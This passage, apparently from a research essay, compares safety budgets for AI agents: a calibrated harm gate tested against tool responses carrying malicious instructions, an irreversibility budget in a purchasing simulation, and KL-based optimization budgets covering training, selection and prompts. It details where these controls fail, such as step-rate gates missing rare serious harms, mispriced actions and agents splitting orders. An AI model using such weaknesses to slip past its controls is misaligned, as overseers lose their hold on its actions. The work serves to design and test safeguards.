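Recent work on AI agents also sets cumulative limits, but on harm instead of departure from a base policy. In G-CARB, a program scores each action before the agent carries it out and stops the agent if the score exceeds a threshold. A ledger records whether any of five kinds of harm has occurred, such as a leak of private data or an unauthorized payment. Yu and colleagues choose the threshold by replaying n logged runs. They take the most permissive threshold that satisfies

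(1 + number of runs with harm before the stop)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted risk per run. If new runs resemble the logged ones, the expected share of runs with recorded harm is at most α.

They compared this with a gate that limits the rate of harmful steps. They tested two language models, with limits of 5% and 10%, on a benchmark where tool responses contain malicious instructions. The step-based gate kept the rate between 2.7% and 4.4%, but harm occurred in 13.3% to 22.5% of runs. In three of the four tests, harm was as frequent as with no gate. One harmful action among many harmless ones gives a low rate, however serious it is. An optimization budget would have the same flaw if it limited only the average log ratio per decision.

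G-CARB kept the average harm per run within both limits, but with a limit of 5%, it interrupted about half of one model's runs and 99% of the other's. A gate that cannot distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones must block both. For example, if a fifth of otherwise identical emails leak data and the limit is 5%, Yu and colleagues' formula requires the gate to block at least three quarters of the harmless ones. The method also can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of logged runs used for calibration. Yu and colleagues used 492 runs for each calibration, so their lowest possible limit was about 0.2%. A limit of one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 runs.

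Mohammadi's irreversibility budget prices each action in advance at a high estimate, the 95th percentile, of the loss that would remain after refunds and other remedies. In the purchasing simulation, a shared account based on these estimates kept all 300 runs within the company's tolerance. It allowed all routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the rush that followed.

The protection depends on how much each decision counts against the total. When Mohammadi halved these amounts, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance. When the amounts were correct for normal conditions but the price alert also made losses harder to recover, 59% of runs exceeded it, while the recorded total still appeared safe. Amounts four times too high were safe but blocked 95% of the proposed value.

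An optimization budget doesn't require prices. An agent can't evade it by splitting a large order into many small ones, because the log ratios of the parts add up to the log ratio of the whole. But the budget can leave out harms that a price would include. If human buyers would also have rushed to buy after the price alert, agents that imitate them have a log ratio of zero and use none of the budget. The danger is then part of the base policy's own risk.

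| | Harm budget | Optimization budget |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds up | Recorded or expected losses | Log ratios relative to the base policy |
| What the designer must know | Which harms to count, their size and how they occur together | The base policy's probability for each action, and its total risk |
| Harms it can miss | Those that nobody listed or that have the wrong price | Those that the base policy already causes |
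| Effect of an unusual but harmless action | No charge | Full charge |

A designer can count both measured harm and departure from a safe policy, or use measured harm to set the permitted departure. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes the second approach. Its method starts with a safe policy and an optimized one, caps the ratio of each action's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the safe one, and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. It chooses the cap from data on harm and returns to the safe policy if no cap meets the permitted risk.

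An optimization account should record the ratio after rescaling, which can be much larger than the cap. Suppose the safe policy takes an action one time in a million, while the optimized policy takes it 90% of the time and otherwise acts like the safe policy. With a cap of 10, the weights add up to only about 0.1 before rescaling, so the action ends up nearly 100 times as likely as under the safe policy.

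### One measure for training, selection and prompts

Training steps, numbers of samples and edits to a prompt can't be added together. Wahi's common measure, the KL divergence from the original system averaged over its tasks, covers all three.

If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, this KL limits how much optimization can change the average error:

change in average error ≤ M · √(KL/2).

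Suppose the error lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so M is 0.4. A KL of 0.1 nats can then change the average error by at most 0.09. At 2 nats or more, the formula gives no better limit than M itself. Averaging over tasks can also hide a large KL on a few of them. If one task in 1,000 has a KL of 10 nats and the others have none, the average is only 0.01 nats.

Log ratios account for several methods at once, and more strictly. Suppose the original model with its original prompt would give an answer with probability e^−80, while the trained model with a rewritten prompt gives it with probability e^−76. Training and the new prompt together contribute 4 nats, and the operator doesn't have to separate them. If the operator draws eight answers and serves the best one, selection adds at most ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. The total for this answer is then at most about 6.1 nats.

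That calculation covers only one answer, but a guarantee needs a limit that holds for every possible answer. For selection, ln n is such a limit, but for prompts there is usually none. Limiting each revision doesn't solve this because, as Wahi points out, a single edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large change.

One exception is a prompt chosen from a fixed pool, which works like the employer's single choice among 148 clerks. If the base policy is to use a random prompt from a pool of 1,000, choosing the best one by the proxy uses at most 6.9 nats in total. Similarly, a developer who trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score uses up to 2.1 nats on top of whatever the training used.

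Changes to the agent's tools need separate treatment. Wahi notes that giving an agent access to files can't count as a small edit to its prompt if the files include the answers to a test. A base policy without access to those files has zero probability of opening them, so the log ratio for that action is infinite. The designer then needs a new base policy that includes the tool, along with a new estimate of its risk.
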